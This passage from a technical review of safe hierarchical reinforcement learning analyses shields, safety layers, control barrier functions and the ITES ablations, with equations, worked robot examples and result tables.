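| Single policy, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Single policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield in the hierarchical system made only one veto in every four episodes, so most of the improvement over the shielded single policy probably came from better proposals, although the test did not include the hierarchy without a shield. On a larger grid, all four variants that Malik tested survived all 200 steps, including the single policy with no shield, so that experiment can't show which component matters. The preprint also contains leftover drafting notes, so its figures need confirmation.

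Malik says the shield enforces the constraint regardless of the policy, but the shielded single policy had an average peak load of 1.14. The shield could only veto an action and do nothing, which doesn't relieve a line that an outage has already overloaded.

### When no option passes the filter

The overloaded grid is a case of an empty filter, a state in which the shield finds no acceptable choice. Reweighting can hide an empty filter. Suppose the manager has two options with safety 0.01 and 0.02 and no preference between them. The shield rescales the weights and picks the second option two thirds of the time, as it would if the values were 0.4 and 0.8. The denominator of the POS formula is 0.015 in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so a designer can use a low value as an alarm. If every option has a safety of exactly 0, the formula divides by zero.

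A filter with a threshold detects the problem but needs a fallback. The simplest is to stop. Stopping is always safe under the LogiCity rules, and the baselines that choose single actions can do it, but the manager's four options don't include it. A designer who adds a threshold to POS should therefore also add an option to wait. Stopping does not help in the power grid, or for a robot that is sliding towards water. Some shields instead have a backup policy that takes over whenever the shield can't certify the proposed action.

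If no safe choice exists, the system can still pick the least harmful one. Outside the feasible region, Li and colleagues' policy stops maximising reward and instead reduces the worst future violation. Ganai and colleagues object that this may never bring the agent back to safety. For example, if a robot stands in water 0.8 deep, one option might lead straight to dry ground and another to a pool 0.2 deep where it stays for good. The worst violation is 0.8 either way, so both options score the same. Ganai and colleagues instead minimise the discounted sum of violations, which favours dry ground. They prove that in a deterministic environment, with a discount factor close enough to 1, the best policy under this rule returns to the feasible region whenever a return is possible.

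It is better to avoid states where the filter rejects every option. A reachability filter does this by accepting an option only if another acceptable option can follow it from the handover state. If the filter's values are exact and the first decision has a safe option, the manager always has an option to choose. A filter like POS, which checks an option only until it stops, can let the manager take a series of individually safe options that leads to a state where none are left.

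### Interrupting an option

A manager that can interrupt an option avoids harm that a committed manager can't, as in the example of the jammed wheels, if a safe alternative exists. The benefit of interruption to a filter depends on how early the warning comes. If there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian will step onto the street halfway through an option, and continuing would then certainly break the rule, a manager committed to the option has a 10% risk of breaking it.

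On the Stochastic Map, a robot that tries to stop repeats its last move with probability 0.3. If it first notices a pedestrian in the next cell, it fails to stop in time in 30% of cases, and the total risk is 3%. With one more cell of warning, it would have to fail twice in a row, which lowers the total risk to 0.9%.

POS can already support this check because its recursive critic estimates the safety of the rest of the option from every state along the way. The manager could compare that estimate with a threshold at each step and choose again when it falls below the threshold. The estimate assumes that the option will run to its end, so it tends to overstate the risk for a manager that can interrupt. In the LogiCity experiments, options always ran to the next intersection unless the episode ended first.

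HiSaRL and Lyapunov-RRT both interrupt subgoals. HiSaRL turns the robot back when it strays, and Lyapunov-RRT chooses a new target at every step. A robot that is interrupted too often keeps turning back and makes no progress. In the HiSaRL tests, stronger attacks sometimes left the robot closer to its plan because they triggered the turn back so often. A designer can reduce this switching by requiring the new choice to be clearly safer than the current one.

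Interruption also creates new handover states. The designer may have checked that the next option can start safely where the previous one normally ends, but an interrupted option can end anywhere along its path. *Hybrid Systems Neural Control with Region-of-Attraction Planner* applies the same kind of test to a system that switches between modes, choosing each switch so that the system lands in the next controller's region of attraction. A manager that interrupts options needs such a test for every state where it might interrupt. Otherwise, it may abandon a risky option in a state where no other option can safely start.

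## How are workers themselves made safe?

A filter on the manager's choices can reject a worker's behaviour but can't improve it. If every option runs through the water, an accurate filter rejects them all and the robot stays where it is. To give the manager a safe option, designers have to change the worker, either by changing what it learns to maximise or by checking each of its actions.

### Penalising unpredictable options

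*Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018; journal version 2021) was an early attempt to train safe options. It builds on option-critic, a 2017 method that learns the options along with the manager instead of taking them from the designer. Option-critic trains each option's policy and termination condition on the task reward, so an option learns a harmful route whenever that route earns more reward.

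Their safety signal comes from the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the learner expected from an action and what it got. For action $a$ in state $s$ while option $o$ is running, the error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma\, U(s',o) - Q_U(s,o,a)$$

where $Q_U(s,o,a)$ is the expected return of the action and $U(s',o)$ is the value of arriving in $s'$ with the option still running. $U$ takes into account that the option may stop there and the manager may choose again. If the worker expected 10 from a step, received no reward and landed in a state with a discounted value of 8, the error is −2.

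Jain and colleagues define the controllability of a state and option as the negative expected square of this error, and add it to the objective with a weight ψ:

$$C(s,o) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_o}\left[\delta^2(s,o,a)\right], \qquad \max\; \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_0,o_0) + \psi\, C(s_0,o_0)\right]$$

Here $s_0$ and $o_0$ are the first state and option of the episode. Once the learner's value estimates are accurate, the errors average to zero, so their mean square equals their variance. Controllability reaches its maximum, zero, when the outcome is fully predictable.

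The gradient for the options' policy parameters θ has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{s,o} \mu(s,o) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_o(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, Q_U(s,o,a) \;-\; \psi \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_{o_0}(a \mid s_0)}{\partial \theta}\, \delta^2(s_0,o_0,a)$$

The first part is the ordinary option-critic gradient. It makes high-value actions more likely in every state, weighted by $\mu(s,o)$, the discounted number of visits to that state with that option. The second part makes actions with large squared errors less likely, but only in the first state and under the first option.

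Suppose a worker can step onto a patch of ice, an action with a value of 10 and a squared error of 75, or go around it, an action with a value of 9.8 and no error. With ψ = 0.05, the penalty lowers the score for stepping onto the ice to 10 − 0.05 × 75 = 6.25, so the worker learns to go around. If it meets the same choice one step later, no penalty applies, and it learns to step onto the ice because 10 is higher than 9.8. The variance of the whole return depends on the errors at every step, but this objective penalizes only the first error.

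The gradient is this short because another term cancels. Differentiating the squared error also produces a term for how δ changes with θ. In the derivation, δ averages over next states, and $Q_U$ is defined as the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so the two change equally with θ and the term vanishes. The same definition would make δ zero for exact values, leaving nothing to penalise. The algorithm does have something to penalise because it computes δ from the reward and next state that actually occurred.

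The penalty also drops out of the gradient for the termination condition. An option still becomes more likely to stop wherever its value falls below the average value of the available options, as in the original method. The manager's rule for choosing options does not change either, so it does not favor the more predictable of two options with the same expected return. Jain and colleagues justify this by assuming that each option's policy handles that option's safety.

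### Why a reliably harmful option passes

Squared errors measure how unexpected an outcome is. An option that crosses the same wet patch every time, and loses exactly 2 points for it, has zero error and perfect controllability once the learner has seen it often enough. An option that usually earns 5 and occasionally earns 50 gets a large penalty, because squaring penalizes unexpected gains as well as losses. Harm that the designer records as a cost separate from the reward doesn't affect δ.

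The first experiment in the paper fits this definition closely. The agent moved through a grid of four rooms to a goal worth 50 points, with some cells marked as frozen. Entering a frozen cell gave a random reward between −15 and 15, which averaged zero, the same as a normal cell. Frozen cells were unsafe only in that their reward varied. The variance of that reward is 75, so at ψ = 0.05 the penalty for stepping on a frozen cell is 3.75, enough to justify about seven extra steps near the goal to avoid one.

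With four options, 600 episodes and 200 trials, returns varied less at ψ = 0.05 than without the penalty. Over 80 test trials, agents without the penalty used both hallways about equally, while penalised agents mostly took the one without ice. Episodes could start in any cell except the goal, which probably helped because, over many episodes, the first-state penalty applied to cells all over the grid. In a task with a fixed start, it would directly affect only one cell.

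In CartPole, where a cart earns a point for each step it keeps a pole upright, ψ = 0.25 gave the fastest learning and less variable returns over 50 trials. The two measures agree here because a falling pole is both the failure and the main surprise.

Jain and colleagues then trained agents on three Atari games for 80 million frames and tested each over 100 games. The table gives average scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

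| Weight ψ | Ms. Pac-Man | Amidar | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2,481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2,711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2,056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2,290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

The best weight ψ raised the score by 19% in Ms. Pac-Man, 22% in Amidar and 5% in Q*bert. It differed between games, and a weight that helped in one could hurt in another. A weight of 0.05 cut the Amidar score by a quarter, and 0.15 cut the Q*bert score from 16,881 to 1,478. The standard deviation in Q*bert also fell sharply, because an agent that always loses early gets predictable scores, so the agent counted as safer by the method's own measure. Jain and colleagues describe agents with ψ above 0.3 as extremely risk-averse, and attribute the poor results in Amidar to reduced exploration.

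The Atari experiments measured score, not harm, so they support only the claim that a small penalty on surprise can help learning. The only evidence that the penalty keeps an agent out of marked states comes from the experiment with frozen cells.

Jain and colleagues suggest extending the penalty from the first state-option pair to every later pair, and starting ψ at zero so that it doesn't suppress early exploration. They also suggest training options with different degrees of controllability, so that the manager can pick a cautious one where caution matters. They note that their method assumes every option is available in every state and computes returns only up to the point where an option ends.

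### Replacing risky actions

A safety layer works on harm directly. When the worker proposes an action that looks too costly, the layer substitutes the nearest acceptable one. In its common form, the layer solves

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \lVert a - a_w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{c}(s,a) \le \xi$$

where $a_w$ is the worker's action and $\hat{c}(s,a)$ is a learned prediction of the cost at the next step. If the prediction is linear in the action, $\hat{c}(s,a) = \hat{c}_0(s) + g(s)^{\top} a$, the answer has a closed form:

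$$a^* = a_w - \max\left(0,\; \frac{\hat{c}_0 + g^{\top} a_w - \xi}{g^{\top} g}\right) g$$

Suppose a robot near the water proposes to move straight towards it at velocity (1,0). Let $\hat{c}_0 = 0.5$, $g = (1,0)$ and the limit ξ = 1. The predicted cost is 1.5, which exceeds the limit by 0.5, so the layer slows the robot to (0.5,0). A proposal to move sideways at (0,1) has a predicted cost of 0.5 and passes unchanged. For this, the worker needs only enough data to learn $\hat{c}$, not a model of the environment.

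*Safe Robot Navigation Using Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller Roza, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) puts such a safety layer under the worker of a two-level hierarchy. Gorbov and colleagues call this kind of system Safe HIRO and list it as having neither safe subgoals nor a world model (a learned simulation of the environment). The manager may therefore keep sending the robot towards the water while the layer keeps slowing it down. *Safe and Efficient Operation with Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Schmoeller da Roza, Roscher and Günnemann, 2023) also places the constraint at the lower level, but its manager gets some feedback from it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez explain that this manager learns to maximise reward while minimising how often the layer has to step in.

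Both groups tested their systems in simulation against a single policy under constraints. The 2022 hierarchy kept more of its performance while staying in the safe region, and the 2023 hierarchy maintained its performance in scenarios where the single policy deteriorated as it prioritised safety. Because the hierarchy and the single policy were both constrained, these results support splitting planning from control under a constraint. They are weaker evidence of how much of the safety came from the layer.

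Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez name two weaknesses of the layer. It predicts only one step ahead, so it can't enforce constraints that need earlier action. Its guarantee also depends on the reliability of the cost model, which is hard to assess when the model is a neural network. The first weakness affects the robot from the earlier example, which approaches the water at 2 metres per second and needs 2 metres to stop. With steps of a tenth of a second, it covers 0.2 metres per step. The layer therefore doesn't intervene until the robot is 0.2 metres from the edge, when it can no longer stop in time.

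Vehicles that can't move sideways have the same difficulty with steering. Gorbov and colleagues point out that the car's limited manoeuvrability in the standard navigation tests they use raises the risk of collision during exploration, particularly in cluttered layouts. The nearest acceptable action may then only postpone the crash by a step.

### Subgoals as a training aid

*Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (SPEIS) uses a hierarchy to help a constrained worker learn. The constraint is the CMDP's cumulative cost limit, $J_c(\pi) \le d$, and the learner needs a cost signal but no equations of motion.

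It addresses the problem that penalizing unsafe steps discourages an untrained robot from exploring. Suppose the robot earns 10 at a goal 50 steps away, which it has never reached, and loses 2 for each wet cell it enters. In its experience, moving earns nothing and sometimes loses 2, while standing still loses nothing. It therefore learns to stand still, which satisfies any safety limit. A subgoal three cells away along a dry path gives it a reward it can reach within a few steps, and a series of such subgoals can lead it to the distant goal.

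SPEIS trains two policies at once. The safe policy is trained to find the best trade-off between reaching goals and staying within a limit on cumulative cost. The subgoal policy learns from the safe policy's experience to propose intermediate targets that guide the safe policy towards distant goals. The subgoals and the safety module are used only during training, so the deployed robot runs a single policy.

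No manager can send the deployed robot a bad subgoal, which removes one source of danger, but there is also nothing to catch a mistake. A safety layer with a sound cost model still works when the worker meets a state it never trained on, whereas a policy that learned safety from a penalty on cost can rely only on what it learned in training.

### Barrier functions at every step

A control barrier function deals with the weakness of the one-step layer by limiting how fast the robot may approach danger. Let $b(s)$ be a function that is at least 0 in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It could be the distance to the water. The worker may take action $a$ only if

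$$\dot{b}(s,a) + \alpha(b(s)) \ge 0$$

where $\dot{b}$ is the rate of change of $b$ under the action and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, $b$ may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so a worker that starts in the safe set and always obeys the condition stays there. The safe set is then an invariant set.

Suppose $\alpha(b) = kb$ with $k = 0.5$ per second, and let $x$ be the robot's distance to the water. If the robot controls its speed $v$ directly, the condition becomes $v \le 0.5x$. The robot may move at 2 metres per second when 4 metres away, but at only 0.5 metres per second when 1 metre away. It slows as it approaches and never reaches the edge.

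Most robots control acceleration, not speed, and the designer then has to apply the condition twice. The speed limit $0.5x - v \ge 0$ becomes a barrier in its own right, and requiring that it never fall too fast gives a limit on the acceleration $u$:

$$u \le k^2 x - 2kv$$

At 4 metres and 2 metres per second, this allows only $u \le -1$, which is the hardest the robot in the example can brake. With $k = 1$, the robot could get as close as 2 metres at the same speed, where the condition would require a braking rate of 2, more than the robot can achieve. The designer therefore has to know how actions move the robot and how hard it can brake, and choose $k$ to match. A smaller $k$ makes the robot more cautious than necessary, since it could stop from 2 metres.

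Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025), in *HMARL-CBF*, build these conditions into the workers of a hierarchy for groups of vehicles. Each vehicle's manager picks one of five skills: cruise, speed up, slow down, change lane to the left, or change lane to the right. A skill ends when it reaches its target, such as a set increase in speed, or when its time runs out. The worker's constraint is state-wise:

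$$b^i_j(o^i_t) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every nearby vehicle or obstacle } j \text{ and every step } t$$

where $o^i_t$ is what vehicle $i$ observes. One such function requires the distance to another vehicle to exceed a radius that grows with speed, and another keeps the vehicle within a fixed distance of the centre line.

At each time step, the worker does the following:

1. A neural network reads the observation and the current skill, and outputs the parameters of a small optimisation problem. These include the equivalent of $k$, the size of the safety circles, and the weights on different actions.
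2. The worker solves the problem, which minimises a quadratic function of the action subject to a barrier condition for each neighbour and obstacle.
3. A further condition pulls the vehicle towards the skill's target speed or heading. The worker can relax this one at a price but cannot relax the barrier conditions, so a lane change waits until the gap is safe.

Because the solution changes smoothly with the parameters, the gradient of the worker's reward can pass back through the optimisation into the network. The reward penalises harsh actions and drifting from the target, and includes a share of the manager's advantage, which measures how much better than average the chosen skill was for the whole group. Learning thus affects how the vehicle drives within the safety conditions. An earlier driving system, hierarchical program-triggered reinforcement learning, also trains a worker for each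 manoeuvre. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe that system as keeping its safety rules in a structured program at the upper level and verifying them formally.

### How far the barrier guarantee reaches

Ahmad and colleagues prove that if the constraints hold when they first apply and the worker satisfies the barrier conditions from then on, the vehicles stay safe. The proof doesn't depend on the manager's choices, so it covers training, when an untrained manager may choose badly, as well as deployment. It assumes that the equations of motion are correct, that no new neighbour is already too close when it appears, and that the optimisation problem has a solution at every step.

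The last requirement can fail when each barrier function allows some action but no single action satisfies all of them. For example, a vehicle with a stopped car ahead and a fast one behind may have to brake for the first and accelerate for the second. The theorem assumes that the worker satisfies its conditions, but doesn't prove that the worker always can.

The main tests used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on five road layouts with between 15 and 40 vehicles. A vehicle succeeds if it reaches its destination and fails if it crashes or leaves the road. A crashed vehicle stays in place as an obstacle for two seconds. The table shows success rates for the on-policy version of HMARL-CBF, two weakened versions of it, and the best of four learned baselines without barrier functions.

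| Layout | Best baseline | HMARL-CBF | Manager picks skills at random | Road-edge constraint randomly off half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 48% | 99% | 94% | 91% |
| Intersection | 73% | 97% | 86% | 80% |
| Roundabout | 85% | 99% | 68% | 60% |
| Bottleneck | 75% | 99% | 65% | 55% |
| Tollgate | 11% | 99% | 91% | 92% |

The success rate was close to 100% from the beginning of training, which methods that learn safety from penalties cannot achieve. The baselines trained for over three times as many iterations and used more than 2,000 hours of individual driving experience. In the bottleneck, raising their safety penalties fivefold lowered the best baseline success rate from 75% to 72%, and raising them tenfold lowered it to 66%. But the baselines had no model of how a vehicle moves, so the gap reflects the use of such a model as well as the hierarchy.

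Replacing the barrier-based worker with a standard controller that had no barrier conditions cut the success rate to 14% at the intersection and to zero everywhere else. Keeping the conditions but fixing their parameters at the edge of the allowed range was almost as bad, with a success rate of 52% in merging and zero elsewhere. The choice of $k$ and related parameters matters as much in traffic as it does for the braking robot.

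Between 1% and 3% of vehicles failed, although there would be no crashes if the guarantee held exactly. Some of these vehicles may have timed out rather than crashed, but some real violations are likely because Ahmad and colleagues use a simplified bicycle model for the barrier conditions, while the simulator moves the vehicles with a full physics engine. When they narrowed the lanes from 3.5 to 3.25 metres, success at the intersection fell from 97% to 90%. They report that vehicles changing lane sometimes got stuck until they timed out and sometimes hit the road boundary, which violates a constraint the barrier functions are meant to enforce. They suggest using robust barrier functions, which allow for errors in the model.

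The results for the random manager are harder to interpret. A third of the vehicles failed in the roundabout and the bottleneck, even though the barrier conditions were the same as before and should have given the same guarantee. Some of these failures may not be crashes, because a vehicle whose manager keeps choosing to slow down may never arrive, and the success rate counts both as failures.

Other changes affected success less. Workers trained at the intersection reached 96% success when Ahmad and colleagues reused them with new managers for merging and for the roundabout. With 20 to 40 vehicles at the intersection, success stayed between 94% and 97%. Safety made trips longer in the roundabout, where the average trip, adjusted for success, took 403 steps, compared with 333 for the fastest baseline.

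Ahmad and colleagues also tested smaller simulated robots that sense their surroundings with lidar and must reach targets without colliding. These robots follow simple equations of motion, so the barrier conditions can match the simulation closely. Compared with three recent methods for controlling groups safely, including one with a Lagrange multiplier, their method combined a high success rate with high reward.

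### Three promises for the same robot

Lower variance, lower expected cost and no violation at any step are easiest to tell apart when they lead to different choices. Suppose the robot can reach (6,0) by three routes. The second runs along a slippery edge, and on one trip in twenty the robot slides into deep water at a cost of 20.

| Route | Reward | Cost | Average of reward minus cost | Variance |
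|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the patch | −6 | always 2 | −8 | 0 |
| Slippery edge | −6 | 20 on one trip in 20 | −7 | 19 |
| Dry route | −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

If each route is treated as a single decision, a worker trained on reward minus cost with a controllability penalty of ψ = 0.1 scores the water route −8, the slippery edge −8.9 and the dry route −10, so it goes straight through the water on every trip. A worker with a cost budget of 1 takes the slippery edge, whose average cost is exactly 1. A worker that may never violate the constraint takes the dry route.

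The last result depends on the worker's model. If the equations of motion leave out the slipping, the edge looks as safe as the long way round and earns 4 points more. The worker with barrier functions then takes the edge and falls in on one trip in twenty, while satisfying every condition that it checks. The worker with a budget learned its costs from real trips, so its estimates at least include the edge's average cost of 1. Barrier functions give the strongest guarantees for a robot whose motion is well understood, but measured costs are the better guide when the danger comes from something the equations omit.

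These guarantees also differ in how a manager can use them over a long task. A manager cannot use low variance to work out how much of a safety budget a task will use. If a worker has an expected cost of 1 per call, twenty calls have an expected cost of 20. A worker that causes no violations adds nothing to the total, however often the manager calls it, provided that each skill ends inside a safe set that the next skill also stays within.

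## Is it enough to constrain one level?

Constraining one level would be enough if the worker never violated its constraint, or if the manager never set a subgoal that led an unconstrained worker to cause harm. Learned systems rarely meet either condition. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leaves it as an exercise for readers to decide whether a barrier function should filter the manager's options, the worker's actions or both.

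To test a version of this question, Gorbov and colleagues built a hierarchy called ITES (Imagine to Ensure Safety) with separate safety terms for the manager and the worker, then removed the terms from one level at a time.

### Safety terms for the manager

ITES extends HRAC, which restricts the manager to subgoals the worker can reach within $k$ steps. The manager chooses a subgoal every 20 steps in the longer tasks and every 10 in the shorter ones. Both levels use the same cost model $C_M$, a neural network that estimates the probability that a nearby position is safe. Gorbov and colleagues train it on a balanced mix of safe and unsafe states from the robot's own experience, because otherwise it could score well by labelling almost everything safe.

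The manager learns to minimise

$$L^h = -Q^h(s,s_g,g) + \beta_{\text{adj}} L_{\text{adj}}(s,s_g) - \beta^h\, C_M(s_g,s) + \lambda\, Q^h_c(s,s_g,g)$$

where $s_g$ is the subgoal and $g$ the final goal. The first term favours subgoals that lead to a high task reward. The second is HRAC's penalty for subgoals that are too far away. The third favours subgoals in safe places, and because $C_M$ is a probability, a position well inside the safe region scores higher than one near its edge. The last term is the Lagrange multiplier times the manager's cost critic.

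The cost critic makes up for a weakness of the cost model, which ignores the route to a location and can give a perfect score to a target behind a wall. With only the first three terms, the manager learned to pick these safe but unreachable subgoals. The cost critic learns from the total cost of the steps that follow each subgoal, so it can assign a high cost to a target that looks safe but tends to lead to high-cost steps.

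The cost critic can't detect every unreachable subgoal. A worker that gets stuck in a hazardous area incurs costs, but one that gets stuck in a safe area incurs none, so only the task reward discourages subgoals that leave it there. Gorbov and colleagues compared ITES with and without the cost critic on one short navigation task and report the results as training curves.

The critic is also a weak budget check because it estimates only the cost still to come, while the budget $d$ stays fixed throughout the episode. A manager that has already used 24 of its 25 units would still pass with an expected future cost of 20. This can also make the multiplier λ fall when it should rise. Suppose a policy has a cost of 40 per episode, spread evenly, with no discounting. Its expected future cost is 40 at the first step and close to 0 at the last, so it averages about 20, which is below the budget. If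 the multiplier's updates draw on states from the whole episode, as training on stored experience normally does, λ falls even though every episode exceeds the budget by 15.

### Safety terms for the worker

A robot can behave unsafely on the way to a safe subgoal. Gorbov and colleagues give the example of a robot that accelerates too much. The earlier robot needs 2 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, so if it reached a subgoal 1 metre from the edge at that speed, it would end up in the water. At 1 metre per second, it would stop in time.

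ITES therefore checks the worker's behaviour in a world model, which consists of eight neural networks that each predict the next state from the current state and action. The check works as follows:

1. Pick a number of steps $n$ at random between 1 and $k-1$.
2. Starting from the current state, let the worker choose an action, predict the next state by averaging the eight networks, and repeat this $n$ times.
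3. Use the cost model to score the position reached, $\phi(s_n)$.

The worker learns to minimise

$$L^l = -Q^l(s,a,s_g) - \beta^l\, C_M(\phi(s_n), s)$$

where $Q^l$ is its expected intrinsic reward for approaching the subgoal. Because every $n$ is equally likely, the score of a single random step equals, on average, the mean safety of the imagined route. Gorbov and colleagues also tried adding up the cost of every imagined step, but training was less stable and the result less safe. They blame gradients that grew out of control over 10 to 20 steps and prediction errors that accumulated along the way.

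Averaging safety over the route makes the worker's constraint soft. In the grid with the wet patch, with subgoal (6,0) and $k = 10$, steps 2 and 3 of the straight route are wet, so two of the nine possible values of $n$ land in water and the route's average safety is 7/9, or 0.78. The dry route scores 1. The straight route earns 16 more points of distance reward, so the worker prefers the dry route only if $\beta^l$ is above 72. The worker has no budget or multiplier of its own, so nothing raises $\beta^l$ during training if it is too low.

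Gorbov and colleagues put the imagined safety check in the worker's loss because, in their experiments, the worker learned to reach subgoals faster than the manager learned to choose them. They say the check could go in the manager's loss instead.

### Results of the full system

Gorbov and colleagues built three long tasks from existing simulations. In two of them, a four-legged robot walks through a maze, one C-shaped and one W-shaped, and each step too close to a wall has a cost of 1. Episodes last at most 500 steps. In the third, SafePusher, a seven-joint robot arm pushes an object to a target, and each step the object spends in a hazardous zone has a cost of 1. Its episodes last 100 steps. The cost budgets are 25 for the C-shaped maze, 200 for the W-shaped maze and 25 for SafePusher.

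Each baseline uses a single policy. CUP, FOCOPS and the Lagrangian versions of the standard learners TD3 and PPO are general methods for solving CMDPs. SafeDreamer plans in a learned world model, and TD3L/R adds a curriculum of intermediate targets to Lagrangian TD3. The table shows the share of trials that reached the goal and the average cost per episode, over five random seeds.

| Method | C maze: success | C maze: cost (budget 25) | W maze: success | W maze: cost (budget 200) | Pusher: success | Pusher: cost (budget 25) |
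|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 88% | 15 | 35% | 183 | 42% | 13 |
| TD3L/R | 38% | 84 | 5% | 154 | – | – |
| Lagrangian PPO | 20% | 41 | 0% | 105 | 0% | 51 |
| Lagrangian TD3 | 13% | 133 | 0% | 129 | 5% | 55 |
| SafeDreamer | 0% | 13 | 0% | 216 | 0% | 7 |
| CUP | 0% | 7 | 0% | 104 | 1% | 46 |
| FOCOPS | 0% | 19 | 0% | 141 | 0% | 56 |

In the C-shaped maze, SafeDreamer, CUP and FOCOPS all met the budget, and two of them had a lower cost than ITES, but none ever reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues explain that these robots mostly stayed still. The reward depends on the straight-line distance to the goal, so a robot has to accept lower rewards for a while to get around a wall, and a single policy that favors immediate reward doesn't do this. Since standing still keeps the cost low, costs are a poor basis for comparing safety unless the systems complete the task at similar rates.

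ITES kept its average cost below the budget in all three tasks, but not necessarily in every run. In the preprint, Gorbov and colleagues say the method consistently met the budget across seeds, but in the journal abstract they claim only that the mean cost stayed below it, which fits the data better. In the C-shaped maze, the mean cost was 15.2 with a spread of 17.3. Five runs with that mean and costs between 0 and the budget of 25 can't have a standard deviation above about 14, so if 17.3 is the standard deviation across seeds, at least one seed exceeded the budget.

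The budget in the W-shaped maze was also loose. It let the robot spend 40% of a full episode too close to a wall. ITES used 183 of the 200 units, more than any baseline except SafeDreamer.

Single policies were more competitive on shorter navigation tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, with a cost budget of 40. In the task with a simple point robot, ITES earned a reward of 19.6 at a cost of 33, while FOCOPS earned 15.0 at a cost of 34. Hierarchy helped there too, but a single policy could move and stay within the budget on average.

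### Removing one level's safety terms

To separate the contributions of the two levels, Gorbov and colleagues trained two versions of ITES in the C-shaped maze, one without the worker's safety term and one without the manager's safety terms, using five seeds for each.

Adding safety terms to the manager substantially lowered both the cost per episode and the cost rate over all of training. With those terms alone, though, the cost varied a lot between runs, which Gorbov and colleagues attribute to violations on the way to safe subgoals. Adding the worker's safety term lowered the cost further and reduced the variation.

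This division of labour makes sense given what each level controls. The manager decides whether the robot goes near a wall, so it has a large effect on the average. The worker decides how closely the robot cuts a corner and how fast it moves, which can differ between runs even when the subgoals are the same. If the budget only has to hold on average, constraining the manager may be enough. If every run has to stay within the budget, the variation between runs matters more, and a manager that chooses a subgoal every 20 steps can do little to reduce it.

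The comparison with HRAC-LAG supports the same conclusion. Gorbov and colleagues created this baseline because they found no other fully trainable method that combined hierarchy and safety. It adds a Lagrange multiplier to HRAC's manager, but has no score for safe subgoals and no safety term for the worker. In the C-shaped maze, HRAC-LAG, ITES and unconstrained HRAC all reached the goal in about nine out of ten trials, so their costs can be compared fairly. ITES reduced the cost by 42%, apparently relative to HRAC-LAG. If so, and if the figure describes the final cost, HRAC-LAG ended at about 26, just over the budget.

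But HRAC-LAG differs from ITES at both levels, so the 42% can't be credited to the worker's constraint. Gorbov and colleagues blame HRAC-LAG's noisy cost estimates. If its multiplier also learns from future cost, it may have the weakness described above, where λ falls while episodes exceed the budget.

In SafePusher, ITES succeeded 18% more often than unconstrained HRAC. Constraints usually reduce performance somewhat, but here the cost signal seems to have also guided learning, because an arm that keeps the object out of the hazardous zone also tends to push it along a better path.

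A further test removed the manager. On the Safety Gym task with the point robot, a single policy that used the worker's imagined safety check had a much higher cost than ITES. The check covers only 10 steps, and Gorbov and colleagues couldn't extend it because the world model's predictions diverged. ITES also looks 10 steps ahead, but its manager chooses where those steps lead and has a cost critic that covers the rest of the episode. The test removed both the hierarchy and the manager's constraint, so it can't show whether the higher cost came from losing the planning or the constraint.

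### How much the ablation can settle

Gorbov and colleagues compare the two levels in only one maze, and they report the results as training curves with a short description. They say little about the worker-only version beyond the finding that the manager's safety terms lower the cost. Their ranking of the levels could change in a task where most of the danger comes from how the robot moves, such as driving on ice.

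The maze also makes it easier to keep the robot safe by constraining the manager. The robot observes its coordinates, joint angles and velocities but not the walls, so the cost model can only learn which coordinates are unsafe. This is enough because the walls never move. On a street with pedestrians, a position that was safe when the manager chose it may be unsafe 20 steps later, so the worker would have to do more to avoid collisions.

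The cost model needs time to learn even a fixed map. Before the main training, Gorbov and colleagues collected 30,000 random steps, after which the model recognised only 20% to 30% of the hazardous states in the C-shaped maze. The model became reliable after about 500,000 steps. Until then, neither level's safety terms could steer the robot away from most hazards.

The weights on the safety terms are another difficulty. Gorbov and colleagues set them by hand for each group of tasks:

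| | Manager's weight $\beta^h$ | Worker's weight $\beta^l$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes and SafePusher | 800 | 6 |
| Safety Gym | 10 | 0.001 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the manager and the worker learn from different rewards. But the worker's weight in Safety Gym is very small. Since $C_M$ lies between 0 and 1, the safety term can change the worker's loss by at most 0.001. The worker gains the same amount of intrinsic reward by being 0.001 units closer to its subgoal for one step. Unless the code rescales the worker's reward, ITES in Safety Gym was close to a system that constrains only the manager, and it still met the budget on average.

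Removing a term without retuning the remaining weights also puts the reduced systems at a disadvantage. A system that constrains only the manager might do better with a weight above 800, and one that constrains only the worker might need a weight far above 6. The ablation shows that each term helped at these weights, but not that a designer must constrain both levels.

### Other studies that vary the constrained level

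Gorbov and colleagues also compared ITES with Safe HIRO, which constrains only the worker, on a task where a simulated car drives between two walls. The benchmark's cost depends on speed and distance to the walls and can be negative. ITES earned a reward of 750 with a cost of −229, and Safe HIRO earned 216 with a cost of −480. Safe HIRO was more cautious, but its cost signal included the distance to the walls, which ITES didn't use. ITES never entered the danger zone, so Safe HIRO's lower cost probably came from driving more slowly or keeping farther from the walls. With a simple cost of 0 or 1, Safe HIRO couldn't train, because its safety layer needs a cost that changes smoothly.

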